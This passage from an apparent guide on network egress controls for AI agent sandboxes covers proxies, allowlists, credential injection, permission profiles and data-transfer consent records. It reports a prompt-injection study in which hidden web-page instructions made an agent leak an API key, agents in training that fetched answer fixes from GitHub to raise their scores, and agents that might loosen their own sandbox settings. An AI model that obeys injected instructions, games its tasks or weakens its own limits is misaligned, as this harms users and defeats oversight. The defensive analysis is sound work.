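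Other protocols raise the same issue, since almost any message that leaves the machine can carry a little data. Docker sends its sandboxes' ordinary connections through a proxy on the host and blocks ICMP, the protocol ping uses. It applies the network policy to UDP, which most name lookups use, but still labels this support experimental.

### Private addresses and redirects

The address check in step 4 matters because the proxy may have a route to internal systems that the sandbox can't reach, such as the hospital's internal database.

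Programs on a cloud machine can request information about it from a private address called the metadata endpoint. This address is especially sensitive because the responses often include temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* lists access to it as an example of lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one system to get into others.

Some legitimate services use private addresses, so a proxy can't always follow the simple rule of refusing them all. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends private connections to the model's provider, so that traffic to the model doesn't cross the public internet. A proxy in that design needs an exception for one private address, written as narrowly as possible.

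A website can redirect a request to a different address, and web libraries usually follow the redirect automatically. If the script's own library follows it, the library sends the proxy a new request, and the proxy checks the new host. If a program outside the sandbox fetches pages for the agent, that program must check the host at every step itself, or an approved site could redirect it to an unapproved one. Neither check can prevent an approved site from forwarding the data from its own servers, because that traffic never passes through the proxy.

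### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Suppose charts.example accepts uploads only with an access key. If the key is in a file or an environment variable inside the sandbox, any package the agent installs can read it and perhaps send it to one of the approved hosts. A thief could then use it from anywhere, even after the session ends.

A proxy can prevent this by adding the key itself. The script sends its upload without a key, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the real key from storage outside the sandbox, and forwards the request. The proxy must be able to change the request, so either it decrypts the request as described above, or the script sends the request unencrypted over the local channel and the proxy encrypts it before sending it out. The proxy can also remove any key that the code supplies, which would have blocked the attacker's key in the Claude Cowork case.

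The cloud version of Claude Code applies the method to git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. According to Anthropic, the git program in the sandbox has only a limited credential for the company's proxy. The proxy verifies that credential and inspects the operation, for instance to check that the agent is uploading changes only to its assigned branch. It then attaches the real token and contacts GitHub.

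Docker's *Isolation layers* lists a credential proxy and a separate virtual machine for each agent among the five layers that protect the host. Docker has a similar arrangement for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. A program on the host holds the private keys and signs login requests from code in the sandbox, which never receives a key.

Injection prevents theft of the credential, but the code can still use it during the session. A hostile package could ask the host to sign a login to any server that accepts the user's key, and only the network policy would block the connection. The git proxy gives better protection because it also checks what the credential is used for.

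Credentials are a weak point in several products. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* gives both E2B and the local version of Claude Code a 1 for credential handling. According to TechRadar, the scheme counts data exfiltration as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers each score at least 2. The local version of Claude Code therefore does not meet that threshold, despite scoring 3 for network strength.

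### What happened when researchers tested an allowlist

*Silent Egress*, a February 2026 study by researchers at eBay, measured how well a destination check works after an attack has misled the model. A user asked an agent to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to make a web request that included the user's API key, and the researchers varied where they hid the instruction, from the title to the text of a link. They also tried reaching the page through redirects and splitting the key across four requests.

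The attacker's server received a request in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless, so a check on the answer alone would have missed most of them. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

The researchers then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs each. The leak probability is the share of runs in which a request reached the attacker.

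| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send a request | Leak probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.000 |
| System prompt forbidding instructions from web content | 66.7% | 0.667 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 1.000 |
| Prompt and tags together | 56.7% | 0.567 |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0.000 |

In the allowlist runs, the hidden instruction misled the model every time, but the data never reached the attacker. With only 30 runs per defence, the smaller differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the hardened prompt is roughly 49% to 81%, so the study can't show that adding the tags helped. The gap between the prompt and the allowlist is far too large to be due to chance.

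That zero was nearly guaranteed, however, because any working comparison would have rejected the attacker's host, evil-collector.net. The researchers chose it because it was clearly not one of the four exact host names on the allowlist. The result is little evidence about an attacker who can use an approved host.

A defence called redirect detection also stopped every leak. It looked for warning signs such as unusual domain endings and words like "collect" in the address, and the study's sample attack used an address containing that word. The attacks didn't adapt to the defences, and an adaptive attack could have used a less conspicuous address. Two filters that inspected the request's contents also had leak probabilities of zero, but those results are hard to interpret. The agent made far fewer attempts in those runs. The paper suggests that the model avoided suspicious-looking data while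 the monitoring was active, but it describes no way for the model to detect the filters.

Other choices made the attack easier than it might be in practice. The researchers used one small model, qwen2.5:7b, placed the secret directly in its context, and gave it a minimal system prompt. Stronger models may resist more of these instructions, as the newer Anthropic results suggest, so the baseline of 1.000 doesn't describe current products.

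The experiment didn't test the route itself, which is its largest omission for an agent that runs code. The allowlist check ran when the agent called its web-request tool. The researchers didn't include a program that ignored the tool and opened its own connection, and they didn't test leaks through name lookups. The experiment therefore supports the rule in step 3 of the upload, but the evidence for the closed route around that rule comes mainly from product documentation and the reports of flaws.

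There is little academic research on this subject. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by their main mechanism and placed only one, on filtering messages between agents, under network egress control. Another paper, which Rashidi classes under isolation, restricts browser agents at the level of web requests. Neither tests whether code in a sandbox can bypass its proxy.

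## How does an execution profile grant network access?

In many agent products, the proxy's rules come from an execution profile that someone selects before the code runs. The table lists the parts of a profile that affect network access, with settings that would suit the patient survey.

| Part | What it controls | Setting for the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Which set of limits applies to this run | survey |
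| Network switch | Whether the code gets any network access | On |
| Destination rules | Which hosts the code may contact | packages.example, model.example, charts.example |
| Limits by program, method and path (optional) | Which program may make which kind of request to which part of a site | Only the package installer may contact packages.example, and only to download |
| Lifetime | When the permission ends | At the end of the analysis |
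| Control over changes | Who may widen the rules | The group's administrator |

A product may lack some of these parts. For example, OpenAI's list of settings for Codex profiles does not include an expiry date, so a profile written for one afternoon's analysis stays usable until someone edits or deletes it.

### Codex's permission profiles

Codex keeps its profiles in a configuration file. In OpenAI's format, a profile for the survey could look like this:

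```toml
default_permissions = "survey"

[permissions.survey]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.survey.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.survey.network.domains]
"packages.example" = "allow"
"model.example" = "allow"
"charts.example" = "allow"
```

The first line selects the profile. The "extends" line bases it on :workspace, a built-in profile that lets commands write only in the project's folders and the system's temporary folders. Codex's other two built-in profiles are :read-only, under which commands can't change files, and :danger-full-access, which removes the local sandbox's restrictions. A custom profile can extend :workspace, :read-only or another custom profile, but not :danger-full-access.

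OpenAI advises users to extend a built-in profile rather than start from nothing, so that the new profile keeps its protections. One of these makes the project's .codex folder read-only. That folder can hold Codex's settings, so an agent that could write there might loosen its limits for the next session.

A destination rule matches one exact host unless it contains a wildcard. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers subdomains such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, and `**.example.com` covers both. A lone `*` covers every public host and works only in an allow rule. Codex strips simple port numbers from patterns before comparing them, so a rule written for `charts.example:443` apparently covers the site's other ports.

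Docker's *Policies* and GitHub's *Network Permissions* show that the same patterns have different meanings in other products. The GitHub rules apply to Agentic Workflows, which run agents as automated jobs on a code repository.

| Pattern | Codex | Docker Sandboxes | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| example.com | That host only | That host only | That host and all its subdomains |
| *.example.com | Subdomains only | Subdomains only | Subdomains and example.com |

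A team that copied its allowlist from Codex to GitHub would allow access to every subdomain of each listed host. If a listed host gives each customer a subdomain, that could include thousands of sites run by people the team doesn't know.

If a host matches both an allow rule and a deny rule, Codex refuses the request. In its file rules, however, a specific path overrides a broader one. A user can therefore deny a documents folder and reopen one subfolder, but can't deny *.example and reopen charts.example. Someone who expected host rules to work like file rules would lose access to a host but wouldn't expose any data.

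Codex's proxy also blocks private and local addresses by default. An exact entry such as "localhost" allows access to one local target, but a wildcard doesn't override the block. If an allowed host name resolves to a private address, the proxy still refuses the connection. A group that reaches its model over a private connection would have to turn on the allow_local_binding setting, which disables this block for the whole profile.

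OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* acknowledges a gap in the guard. Codex doesn't tie the connection to the address it checked, so a host name could switch to a private address after the check, which is known as DNS rebinding. Where hostile name servers are a concern, OpenAI advises adding a control at a lower layer, such as a firewall.

### Network access without domain rules

Codex's older settings have one switch for network access and another for the proxy that applies domain rules. OpenAI documents how they combine:

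| Network access | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | No network access |
| On | Off | Unrestricted direct access |
| On | On | Access only to hosts that the rules allow |

When both switches are on and the user has written no rules, the proxy blocks every outside host. But if the user forgets to turn on the proxy, the network is open.

OpenAI's July 2026 guide is less clear about the newer profiles. It states in one place that a profile with network access enabled uses "full network behavior by default", but its table of settings states that Codex blocks domain requests if a profile has no allow entries.

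Both statements could be true, depending on whether the proxy is running. According to the same table, enabling network access doesn't start the proxy by itself. *feat* (viyatb-oai, 2026), a May 2026 change to Codex's code, supports this reading. It lists the combinations of network access and proxy settings, and the results are the same for profiles and the older settings. With network access on and the proxy off, code in the sandbox has a direct, unrestricted connection. A profile without domain rules would then be open when the proxy is off and closed to outside hosts when it is on.

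After the May change, it is also unclear whether domain rules restrict access when a profile has no setting that turns on the proxy. The July guide includes an example profile that lists hosts but lacks this setting, and OpenAI describes it as allowing access only through the domain rules. Under the combinations listed in May, that profile would give unrestricted access. Codex may have since begun starting the proxy automatically for such profiles, but neither source documents whether it does.

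An update could also have changed what an existing profile does. In March 2026, OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, a technical guide to the proxy, described the profile's "enabled" setting as controlling whether the proxy runs. At that time, an empty allowlist blocked all requests. The May change deliberately separated network access from starting the proxy. A profile that enabled networking but listed no hosts may therefore have been closed in March and open a few months later, without anyone editing it.

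A group using Codex can avoid depending on the answer by explicitly turning on the proxy with `network_proxy = true` under `[features]`. The group should then test the profile by requesting an unlisted host from a real session.

### Presets and fine rules

Many users never write a destination rule, because products offer presets. Docker asks users to choose one when its sandbox software first starts. "Open" allows all outbound traffic, and "Locked Down" blocks everything, including the model's provider, until the user adds rules. "Balanced" blocks traffic by default, except to a preset list of model providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. Users can add rules for every sandbox on the machine or for just one.

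Profiles for xAI's coding agent are coarser still. Each built-in profile either allows or blocks all network access for the programs the agent starts. A custom profile can set restrict_network to true, but xAI's guide describes no way to permit just three hosts, so the survey agent would have to work offline or with an open network.

A preset that sounds narrow can allow access to many domains. The "Common dependencies" list for Codex's cloud tasks contains about 70, including github.com, google.com, azure.com and sourceforge.net. Anyone can open an account on several of these services and receive data there. OpenAI also lets users restrict cloud tasks to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which programs normally use for reading. This would stop an ordinary file upload, but a request can still send data in its URL.

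NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which configures a sandbox called OpenShell, has much finer rules. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, a rule can specify the program, host, port, method and path. The GitHub preset lets only the git program contact github.com, and the Python package preset permits downloads but blocks publishing.

To enforce a limit by program, OpenShell uses the operating system's kernel to identify which file the calling process is running, so a process can't bypass the limit by renaming itself. OpenShell also checks which programs started that process. The first time it encounters a program, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. If someone later replaces the file, the hash no longer matches and OpenShell refuses the request.

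These limits are less useful for interpreters such as Python, because the kernel reports the program as Python whichever script is running. If the survey's upload script is written in Python, a rule that lets Python contact charts.example also lets a malicious Python package contact it. The group could compile the uploader into a separate program and name that program in the rule, but a malicious package might still be able to run the uploader with a different file.

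Limits by method and path work only if the proxy decrypts the traffic. In NemoClaw, the person writing a rule must request decryption by adding a protocol field. Without the field, OpenShell checks the program, host and port, then passes on whatever the code sends. NVIDIA lists omitting this field as a common mistake, but its own preset for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, omits it deliberately because inspection would break the connection method used by one version of the client software.

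| Product | Most specific network rule | Broadest choice |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's coding agent | All network access or none | No sandbox, which is the default |
| Docker Sandboxes | One host and port | All outbound traffic |
| NemoClaw | One program, host, port, method and path | Any program, almost any address, on ports 80 and 443 |

NemoClaw supports fine-grained network rules but doesn't require them. Its "Personal" tier opens the two standard web ports to every program in the sandbox, without checking host names or contents. To stop using that tier, users have to create a new sandbox. The default tier, "Balanced", includes presets for several package sources.

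Narrow rules also take more work to write and maintain, and they fail when a site changes its paths. For the survey, they seem worth the effort for charts.example, where the agent needs only one page. They would help less with packages.example, since a package installer may need files from many paths.

### Profiles that change by phase

An agent often needs a network connection at the start of a job, to install software, and much less afterwards. In Codex's cloud service, a set-up script runs first with full internet access. The agent then works offline unless someone has enabled internet access for that environment. Codex also removes any configured secrets before the agent starts, so the agent's code does not have them.

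Set-up is still a risk because a malicious package can run code while it installs, when the network is open and the secrets are present. The survey group could reduce this risk by keeping the patient file off the machine until set-up has finished.

The same idea could extend to three phases, as design reasoning:

1. Install the packages with only packages.example open and no patient data present.
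2. Analyse the patient file with no network access for commands.
3. Delete the patient file, open charts.example, and upload the summary.

A package that read the rows in the second phase would have no network connection, and the original file would be gone by the third phase. The package could still hide rows in the summary or elsewhere in the sandbox. If the upload ran in a fresh sandbox with only the summary copied in, the summary would be the only place left to hide them.

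*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy built for this kind of switch. The researchers were training agents on tasks that included fixing bugs in public software, and some agents looked up the answers. After the researchers removed the fixes from the local copies of one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The researchers couldn't always cut off the network completely, because set-up needed it to copy repositories and install packages.

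The researchers gave each sandbox its own policy, an ordered list of rules about hosts, paths and methods. The proxy checks requests against these rules, then against presets for common package sources, and refuses any request that matches none of them. After set-up, the training environment switches the sandbox to a stricter policy before the agent runs its first command. The switch is complete only when the new policy is in force and the proxy has closed every connection made under the old one.

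Many proxies check a connection only when it opens. If old connections are not closed when the policy changes, a program started during set-up could keep using its connection to GitHub under a policy that forbids GitHub.

The order of the rules matters too. The public package service for the Go programming language can deliver later versions of a task's repository, including the fix. Zarov and colleagues therefore put rules denying that repository and its copies before the preset that allows Go packages. If their proxy applies the first rule that matches, a denial placed after the preset would have no effect. In Codex and Docker, a deny rule wins wherever it appears.

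The controls the researchers used to keep answers out of the sandbox can also keep the survey group's patient data in. Because the trained agents had administrator rights inside their sandboxes and could rewrite almost any file there, the researchers enforced the rules from outside, through the proxy and a Kubernetes network policy.

### Combining two allowlists

A profile's rules may come from several places, such as an organisation's central settings, a user's own file and a project's folder. Suppose the organisation allows packages.example and model.example, and the survey project allows model.example and charts.example. Write *O* for the organisation's list and *P* for the project's:

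*O* = {packages.example, model.example}

*P* = {model.example, charts.example}

| Method | Hosts opened | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Union (*O* ∪ *P*): either list is enough | packages.example, model.example, charts.example | 3 |
| Organisation's list only (*O*) | packages.example, model.example | 2 |
| Intersection (*O* ∩ *P*): both lists must agree | model.example | 1 |

With a union, neither list can restrict what the other allows. If an attacker changes the project's file to allow every host, the union opens every host, however short the organisation's list is. With an intersection, the same attack opens at most the two hosts the organisation allows. A lower layer that can add hosts is therefore a second way to grant access, and counting it as a second barrier would overstate the protection.

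The intersection in this example makes the survey impossible, because the agent can neither install its package nor publish its charts. An organisation that uses intersections has to list every host that any project may need, and each project then selects from that list. If the list contained the three survey hosts and files.example, the survey project could allow access to those three and keep files.example blocked.

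If either list uses wildcards, comparing the text of the two lists could miss an overlap, such as the one between *.example and charts.example. It is simpler to check each request against both lists separately and allow it only if both permit it.

According to OpenAI's proxy guide, Codex's ordinary restricted modes allow the organisation's domains plus the user's additions, which can include hosts approved during a session. Codex combines the organisation's and user's deny lists in the same way. The agent can reach any host on the combined allowlist that is not on the combined deny list, so an organisation can still exclude particular hosts.

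An administrator can limit Codex to the organisation's list of allowed domains with the managed_allowed_domains_only setting. Codex then ignores users' additions to the list and blocks all other domains without asking for approval. It still applies users' deny rules, so a project can block hosts that the organisation allows, but it must name each one.

When an organisation manages its policy centrally, Docker takes the stricter approach by default and doesn't evaluate local rules unless the administrator delegates that type of rule. GitLab offers the same choice between combining the organisation's list with local entries (flexible mode) and using only the organisation's list (strict mode).

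### Who can change the rules

An organisation's list limits users only if they can't edit it. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session. Network rules meant to be a firm limit therefore belong in the requirements. These rules don't turn on network access when the active profile keeps it off.

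OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the company uses a managed network policy for its own work with Codex. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

Business and enterprise customers can store Codex's requirements centrally. Codex downloads them and keeps a signed copy, but OpenAI states that it continues without them if it has no valid copy and the download fails. This is a fail-open design, so a network fault on a new laptop could leave Codex running without the organisation's allowlist. Codex also reads requirements from a system file on the computer, which doesn't depend on the download, so an organisation could keep its essential limits there.

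Code running under a profile may also be able to change which profile applies in later sessions. xAI's agent reads its profile setting and any custom profiles from the .grok folder in the user's home directory. The sandboxed profiles leave that folder writable so the agent can save its sessions. Unless xAI protects those files separately, a malicious script could select the "off" profile for the next session. An organisation can prevent this by locking the profile in its managed requirements.

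xAI also accepts custom profiles from the project's own folder. A stranger's repository could therefore include a permissive profile with a reassuring name, although it couldn't replace a built-in profile and someone would still have to select it.

NemoClaw stores its network policy outside the sandbox, but the policy can grow while the agent works. When an operator approves a blocked destination, OpenShell adds it to the sandbox's policy. The approval remains after a restart, so permission given for one download could last as long as the sandbox. To clear such approvals, NVIDIA advises destroying the sandbox and creating a new one.

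### What a profile can't express

A profile may not cover everything the agent does. In Codex, it applies to commands in the local sandbox. Browser tools, MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools) and connections to outside apps have their own controls. An administrator can turn off the browser tools and limit which MCP servers users may enable, but the profile's list of domains does not affect them.

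Web search is also separate. By default, Codex's search tool returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces the agent's exposure to live web pages. But the search terms still leave the computer, and a search for a rare diagnosis and a patient's age could reveal information about that patient.

The agent's connection to its model is the most important exception for the survey. xAI states that its network setting for child programs doesn't block the model's API or the agent's web tools. If the group used such a profile to block the network, its scripts couldn't contact model.example, but the agent would still send the twenty printed rows to its model. Docker's "Locked Down" policy does block model providers, because the whole agent runs inside the sandbox.

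Even for traffic it covers, a profile does not restrict which data may go to an allowed host. Suppose the survey's uploader sends five averages to the group's page on charts.example, and later sends the full patient table to the same page. Both uploads come from the same program and use the same method, host and path, so even NemoClaw's most specific rule would have to allow both or refuse both.

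## What does a data-transfer consent record say, and what does it add to an allowlist?

The research group can use a consent record to write a rule about what an upload may contain. For example, the rule could allow Charts Ltd, the invented company that runs charts.example, to receive summary figures but not patient rows.

A record can also settle the harder case of model.example, where the agent printed twenty patient rows and sent them to the model's provider. Suppose the patients signed a form that lets an outside AI company, Model Ltd, analyse their answers but not their free-text comments. The group's record might look like this:

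```yaml
record_id: survey-model
version: 2
status: active
authorised_by: study lead
data_subjects: patients who signed form 4
recipient: Model Ltd
account: survey-group
content_classes: [survey rows without comments]
purpose: analysis of the patient survey
onward_transfer: none
valid_from: 2026-10-01T00:00Z
expires: 2027-01-01T00:00Z
revoked_at: none
legal_basis: patients' consent
evidence: information sheet 4, signed forms
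```

This layout is design reasoning, though most of its fields have counterparts in published formats. Until the end of the year, the agent may send these patients' ages, diagnoses and scores to the group's own account with Model Ltd. It may not send the comments. Each field prevents a particular mistake:

| Field | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| authorised_by | Nobody knows who made the decision or who can reverse it |
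| data_subjects | Rows from patients who refused go out with the rest |
| recipient, account | The data reaches a stranger who uses the same service |
| content_classes | Permission to send averages becomes permission to send everything |
| purpose | A later project reuses the permission for something else |
| onward_transfer | The recipient passes the data to a company the patients never heard of |
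| valid_from, expires | The permission outlives the project |
| status, revoked_at | The agent keeps sending after someone has withdrawn permission |
| version | Two copies disagree, and nobody can tell which is newer |
| legal_basis, evidence | The group can't show why it believed the transfer was lawful |

The software also needs a rule for blank fields. HL7's *Resource Consent*, a draft from an organisation that sets formats for exchanging health records, treats an empty list of data as covering all the data under the consent. In a fail-closed record, a blank field must permit nothing. Otherwise, someone who forgot to fill in the content classes would permit all of them.

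HL7's format requires only a status in every record, so a valid record can lack a recipient and an end date. HL7's *Da Vinci Health Record Exchange (HRex)*, a set of narrower rules for US health records, requires a start date, an end date and at least two parties. The agent's software should likewise reject an incomplete record when someone saves it, before any request depends on it.

### Where the fields come from

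The closest published model is ISO/IEC TS 27560, *Privacy technologies* (2023), a specification for consent records. It defines a consent record as a description of a person's consent to the processing of their data, and of when and how they accepted the notice about that processing. The required fields include the person, the notice, the purpose, the types of data, the organisation in charge, the storage locations and the retention period, but the legal basis is optional.

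The standards bodies issued TS 27560 as guidance, partly to gather feedback for a future standard. StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies* listed it as under revision in July 2026, so its field names may change.

An ISO record describes one person's consent, whereas the survey record covers a whole file. If 400 patients took part and 380 signed the form, the group would hold 380 individual records and one transfer record that refers to them. Somebody has to remove the other 20 patients' rows before the agent opens the file, because a proxy could hardly recognise their rows inside a prompt. If one of the 380 withdraws in November, the group removes that patient's row and issues version 3 of the transfer record, and the other 379 consents still stand.

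The evidence field follows ISO's rules on notices, which require an organisation to keep the version of the notice that the person saw and to record when and how it was presented. Suppose form 3 never mentioned an AI company and form 4 did. A record that contained only "consent given" would not distinguish the two groups of patients, and the difference might be discovered only after their data had been sent.

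ISO lets organisations put several purposes in one record, but a recorded event then applies to all of them. Separate records let a patient withdraw from commercial use without also withdrawing from research.

Programs at different organisations also need to interpret the words in a record the same way. The hospital might use "research" for what the group calls "analysis". *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA* (Pandit, Lindquist and Krog, 2024) expresses ISO's structure in the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), a shared set of machine-readable terms for privacy. The same researchers wrote a guide for implementers, *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV*. The vocabulary comes from DPVCG, a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The schemas are not a W3C standard, according to the group's *DPV Schemas for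 implementing Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC 27560:2023*.

Many of the fields matter legally under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to Pandit and colleagues, Article 7(1) requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it, but doesn't specify a format. Articles 13 and 14 list what the organisation must tell people, including who will receive their data. Article 30 covers the organisation's records of its processing. The table's GDPR column uses Pandit and colleagues' mapping.

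| Subject | ISO/IEC field | HL7 field | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Third-party recipients | Grantee or actor | Articles 13, 14 and 30 |
| Type of data | Personal information (required) | Security label, resource type | Articles 14 and 30 |
| Storage limit | Retention period (required) | None in the consent fields | Articles 13, 14 and 30 |
| Withdrawal | Withdrawal method, events | Status | Articles 7(3), 13 and 14 |
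| What the person saw | Privacy notice (required) | Source document | Article 7(1), Recital 42 |

The survey record's expiry date limits how long the agent may send data, but the record has no retention period to limit how long the recipient may keep it. A group could permit sending for three months and require the recipient to delete each prompt after thirty days, but it would have to put the deletion rule in its contract or add a field to the record.

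HL7's format can express much more complicated permissions than the survey record. Each one starts with a general decision to permit or deny, followed by exceptions, which can have their own exceptions. One HL7 example denies everyone access, then permits one organisation for three years, but denies it access for marketing. If several rules match, the earliest takes precedence.

This nesting suits patients with detailed preferences. In an egress control, it has the same weakness as an allowlist with exceptions, because losing an exception can widen access. A simpler design would use records only to grant permission and would refuse any transfer that no record covers.

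### When someone withdraws permission

A revocation works only if it reaches the component that checks requests. HL7's *Implementation Notes*, written for systems that exchange consent records, warns that a copy may be out of date when another system uses it. The second system can subscribe to changes, or fetch the latest version periodically or at each decision. Either approach requires that the copy identify the system holding the original and that the two systems have a working relationship.

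HL7 lets organisations replace a consent record either by updating it or by creating a new one and marking the old one inactive. With the second method, a crash between the two steps could leave both records active. If the software accepts any active record that permits a transfer, it would then continue to allow transfers for which permission had been withdrawn. Deactivating the old record first avoids this but briefly interrupts transfers.

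Some systems allow access when a consent record expires. IHE's *Privacy Consent on FHIR*, a design for applying patients' choices to health records, has each organisation choose a default for when the system finds no consent or an expired one. The default can deny everything or permit every otherwise authorised use. Under the permissive default, the system would allow otherwise authorised access if a patient's refusal expired or the registry lost it, so the survey group needs the default that denies everything.

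Revoking a consent record doesn't bring back data already sent. If the group withdraws the record in November, the agent stops sending, but Model Ltd still has October's prompts until it deletes them. Published summary figures are even harder to recall because readers may have copied them.

The consent record may also be sensitive. A record that a patient withheld their addiction treatment notes reveals that the notes exist. HL7 observes that systems often pass on only part of a consent statement for this reason. The survey record should therefore stay outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't read or edit it.

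### Patients' consent and the organisation's permission

Despite its name, a consent record stores the organisation's decision to allow a transfer. The patients' consent is only one possible reason for that decision. *Analysis of Privacy Policies to Enhance Informed Consent (Extended Version)* (Pardo and Le Métayer, 2019) gives the example of Parket, an imaginary car-park company whose cameras read number plates. Parket can use the plates for billing without the drivers' consent, because billing is part of its contract with them, but under the GDPR it needs their consent to use the plates for commercial offers.

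A health service may likewise share records for treatment without asking each time. HL7 says that wider policy first determines whether the transfer depends on consent, and only then does the system look for the relevant patients' records. *DataProVe* (Ta, 2020) describes a tool for checking data-protection policies that separates the same questions. Each transfer rule in the tool has a yes-or-no entry for whether consent is necessary, next to the permitted recipients and purposes.

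If a company lets its agent send source code to a hosted model, the transfer may not involve anyone's personal consent, but the company still has to decide which provider may receive the code. The record would then set data_subjects to "none" and name the manager who approved the transfer.

A stored record doesn't make consent valid either. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Pandit and colleagues stress that a consent record, even with a link to the notice, can't prove that the consent met those conditions. For example, the record would look the same if a patient had consented because they believed that refusing would affect their treatment.

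Software can check that the legal_basis field has a value and that the evidence exists, but a person has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The study lead can't consent on the patients' behalf. The patients' signatures don't oblige the group to send anything, so if the group stops trusting Model Ltd, it can revoke the record while every signed form remains in force.

### Judging a flow of information by its context

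The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why a list of hosts captures so little of what matters in a transfer. She argues that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from, not on whether it stays secret. A patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist, but would object if the doctor passed it to the patient's employer.

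The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information is shared, such as "in confidence" or "with the patient's consent". Changing any of these five can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

| Part of the flow | The twenty rows | Host allowlist | Consent record |
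|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The group's agent | The sandbox the list applies to | No field in the example |
| Recipient | Model Ltd | A host name | recipient, account |
| Subject | The patients | Nothing | data_subjects |
| Type of information | Ages, diagnoses, scores | Nothing | content_classes |
| Transmission principle | With consent, for this analysis only | Nothing | purpose, onward_transfer, legal_basis |

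The allowlist covers the sender and roughly identifies the recipient. If Model Ltd began training its models on customers' prompts, the host, the rows and the patients would stay the same, and the allowlist would still permit the request. But the transmission principle would have changed, and the patients might well object.

The table also shows that the example record has no field for the sender. One group with one agent can manage without it, but in a hospital where several teams share a store of records, leaving it out could let one team's agent use a permission that another team had obtained.

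A record can list all five parts and still permit a flow that Nissenbaum would criticise. Patients sometimes sign forms because they feel they have no choice, and an organisation can authorise something its patients would find shocking. A flow can also fit the norms of medicine without any individual's consent, as when a doctor reports a dangerous infection to a health authority. The record describes the flow in enough detail to judge, but people who know the setting still have to judge it.

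### Comparing terms before sending

Pardo and Le Métayer's privacy language, PILOT, turns several of these parts into conditions that a program can check. A PILOT policy consists of a type of data, a rule for collecting it, and a set of rules for passing it on. Each rule contains a condition, a permitted recipient, the permitted purposes, and a deadline for erasing the data. The person writes a policy setting out what they allow, and the company writes one setting out what it intends to do.

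In the car-park example, Parket wants to send offers to frequent customers and to share their number plates with its sister company, ParketWW. A driver called Alice wants the offers, but only in Lyon, and doesn't want Parket to share her data.

| | Parket's policy | Alice's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Number plate | Number plate |
| Recipient | Parket | Parket |
| Condition | None | The car is in Lyon |
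| Purpose | Commercial offers | Commercial offers |
| Deadline | 21 March 2019 | 21 March 2019 |
| Onward transfer | ParketWW, until 26 April 2019 | None |

The last row shows a transfer that Parket's policy includes and Alice's doesn't, so her device refuses consent on those terms. It can send her policy to Parket, which may then offer narrower terms that she would accept.

Pardo and Le Métayer (2024), in *Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent*, define the comparison precisely. Write *C* for the company's policy and *P* for the person's. *C* ⊑ *P* means that *C* asks for no more than *P* allows: the same or narrower data, recipient and purposes, the same or an earlier deadline, and no onward transfer that *P* lacks. Categories can nest, so a policy that allows "address" also allows "city". The person's device may send an item only if all of these hold:

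1. It has the company's policy *C* as well as the person's own policy *P*.
2. Both policies cover this type of data and this recipient.
3. The conditions in both policies are true, and neither deadline has passed.
4. *C* ⊑ *P*.

Parket can pass the data to ParketWW only if the policy attached to the plate contains a transfer rule that covers ParketWW. The rule's condition must hold, and neither its deadline nor the deadline for Parket's own use can have passed. ParketWW's policy must also permit no more than the rule allows. The restrictions therefore still apply after Parket passes the data on.

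In the survey example, the group would compare Model Ltd's terms with its own record before the agent sends any prompts. If the terms let Model Ltd share prompts with a subcontractor, they conflict with "onward_transfer: none", and the software blocks the transfer. Companies rarely publish their terms in PILOT, so someone would have to read the contract and fill in the fields.

PILOT also splits enforcement between the two parties. The sender checks the recipient and the condition, and the recipient enforces the purposes and the deadline. An egress proxy acts for the sender, so it can stop rows from going to the wrong company but can't monitor what the recipient later does with them. The group depends on contracts, audits and trust for the recipient's conduct.

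Even the sender's side is vulnerable if the agent declares its own purpose. IHE's design assumes an earlier step has established whether the requester may claim a given purpose. A survey agent misled by a prompt injection could label any upload "analysis of the patient survey". The group can avoid this by fixing the purpose when a person starts the session and not letting the agent set or change the label.

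### What the model checker established

A model checker is a program that explores every state a small mathematical model can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. Pardo and Le Métayer wrote PILOT's rules in TLA+, a language for describing systems, and checked two requirements:

- A company holds data only under a policy that complies with the person's own.
- Before a company collects an item from a person, that person has received the company's policy for that type of data.

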